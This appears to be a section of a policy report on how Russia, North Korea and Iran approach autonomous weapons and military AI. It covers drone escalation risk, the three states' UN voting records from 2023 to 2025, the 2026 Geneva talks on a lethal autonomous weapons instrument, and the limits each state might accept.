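Rulers who fear coups dislike delegating the use of force to officers or software. An autonomous weapon that acted against the ruler's wishes would threaten the ruler as well as the enemy. North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un alone the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russian military writers want people to remain firmly in control for now.

This argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for small drones. Moscow has evidently allowed drones with no link to an operator to attack a city. A ruler who expects to be the first target also has reason to give up some control in advance. Iran reorganised the IRGC into provincial commands years ago so that it could keep fighting if the leadership died, and its forces kept firing after the strikes that killed Khamenei.

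Crude weapons often fail harmlessly. Most of the drones in Poland fell in fields, and jammed drones usually miss. But a simple drone cannot detect that something has gone wrong, so whether it does harm depends on where it comes down.

The best-supported reason for optimism is that losing a drone provokes a state less than losing a pilot. Iran shot down a large American RQ-4 drone on 20 June 2019. Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute and said that killing an estimated 150 people was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) describes an experiment in which players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

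Governments send drones where they would not send pilots, because losing a drone is safer than losing a piloted aircraft. If an incident with a drone were a tenth as likely to cause a war as one with a piloted aircraft, but such incidents were twenty times as common, the total risk would double. Nobody knows the real ratios, but incidents around Russia and Korea have clearly become more frequent.

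### Votes at the United Nations

The three states have opposed or declined to support nearly every UN text on the subject. The positions below come from Computer Weekly for 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* for 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. The 2023 vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the others were in the full Assembly.

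| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Abstained |
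| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Not among the nine against |

In UN votes on autonomous weapons, North Korea moved from abstaining to opposing after it signed its treaty with Russia in June 2024 and sent troops that autumn. It had also just shown its first attack drones, so either loyalty to Russia or self-interest could explain the change. Iran has abstained each time. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Iran, Russia and the United States among the states that asked for separate votes on the autonomous weapons resolution.

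Russia, Iran and North Korea are less isolated in UN votes on military AI than they used to be. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, saying it risked leading to a global governance regime for the technology. The United States, Britain and France also voted with Russia against the resolution on nuclear command, which demanded human control over such systems. All four have promised human control, so a vote against that text is poor evidence that a state wants machines to launch missiles.

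Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The convention works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. North Korea and Iran have not joined it.

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a UN text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. A week-long review conference in November was to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and the conference never formally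 adopted an agenda.

The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, according to the former UN nuclear official Tariq Rauf, quoted in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Rauf says Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. If the process fails, its supporters may write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with cluster munitions, but Russia would not have to sign it.

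### Limits each state might accept

Russia would probably accept non-binding principles, and perhaps a joint statement with Washington that only people may order a nuclear launch. It has already made that promise, and no outsider could inspect its command system to check. It is very unlikely to accept a ban on drones that choose their own targets while it is using them in Ukraine. Warnings about stray drones are more realistic. Belarus told Poland about the approaching drones on the night of the 2025 incident, and the Polish commander confirmed this.

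North Korea has accepted a limit on drones before. Its 2018 military agreement with the South kept drones 10 km from the border in the west and 15 km in the east. The North broke the agreement in December 2022 by sending five drones across the border, one of which entered the edge of the restricted airspace around the president's office in Seoul. It abandoned the agreement in November 2023. Kim would need something in return for accepting a new zone, and he currently presents the South as an enemy.

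Iran's abstentions leave it the most room to change its position. The strikes that began the 2026 war gave it good reason to want rules restraining Israeli and American AI targeting, and in 2015 it accepted strict inspections of its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. But it has long refused to bargain over its missiles, and it relies on its drones for the same purpose as those missiles.

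For all three states, limits on where drones may fly are easier to enforce than limits on their software. Radar can often detect a drone that crosses a boundary, but engineers can change whether the software requires a pilot to confirm a target, and they can do so between flights.
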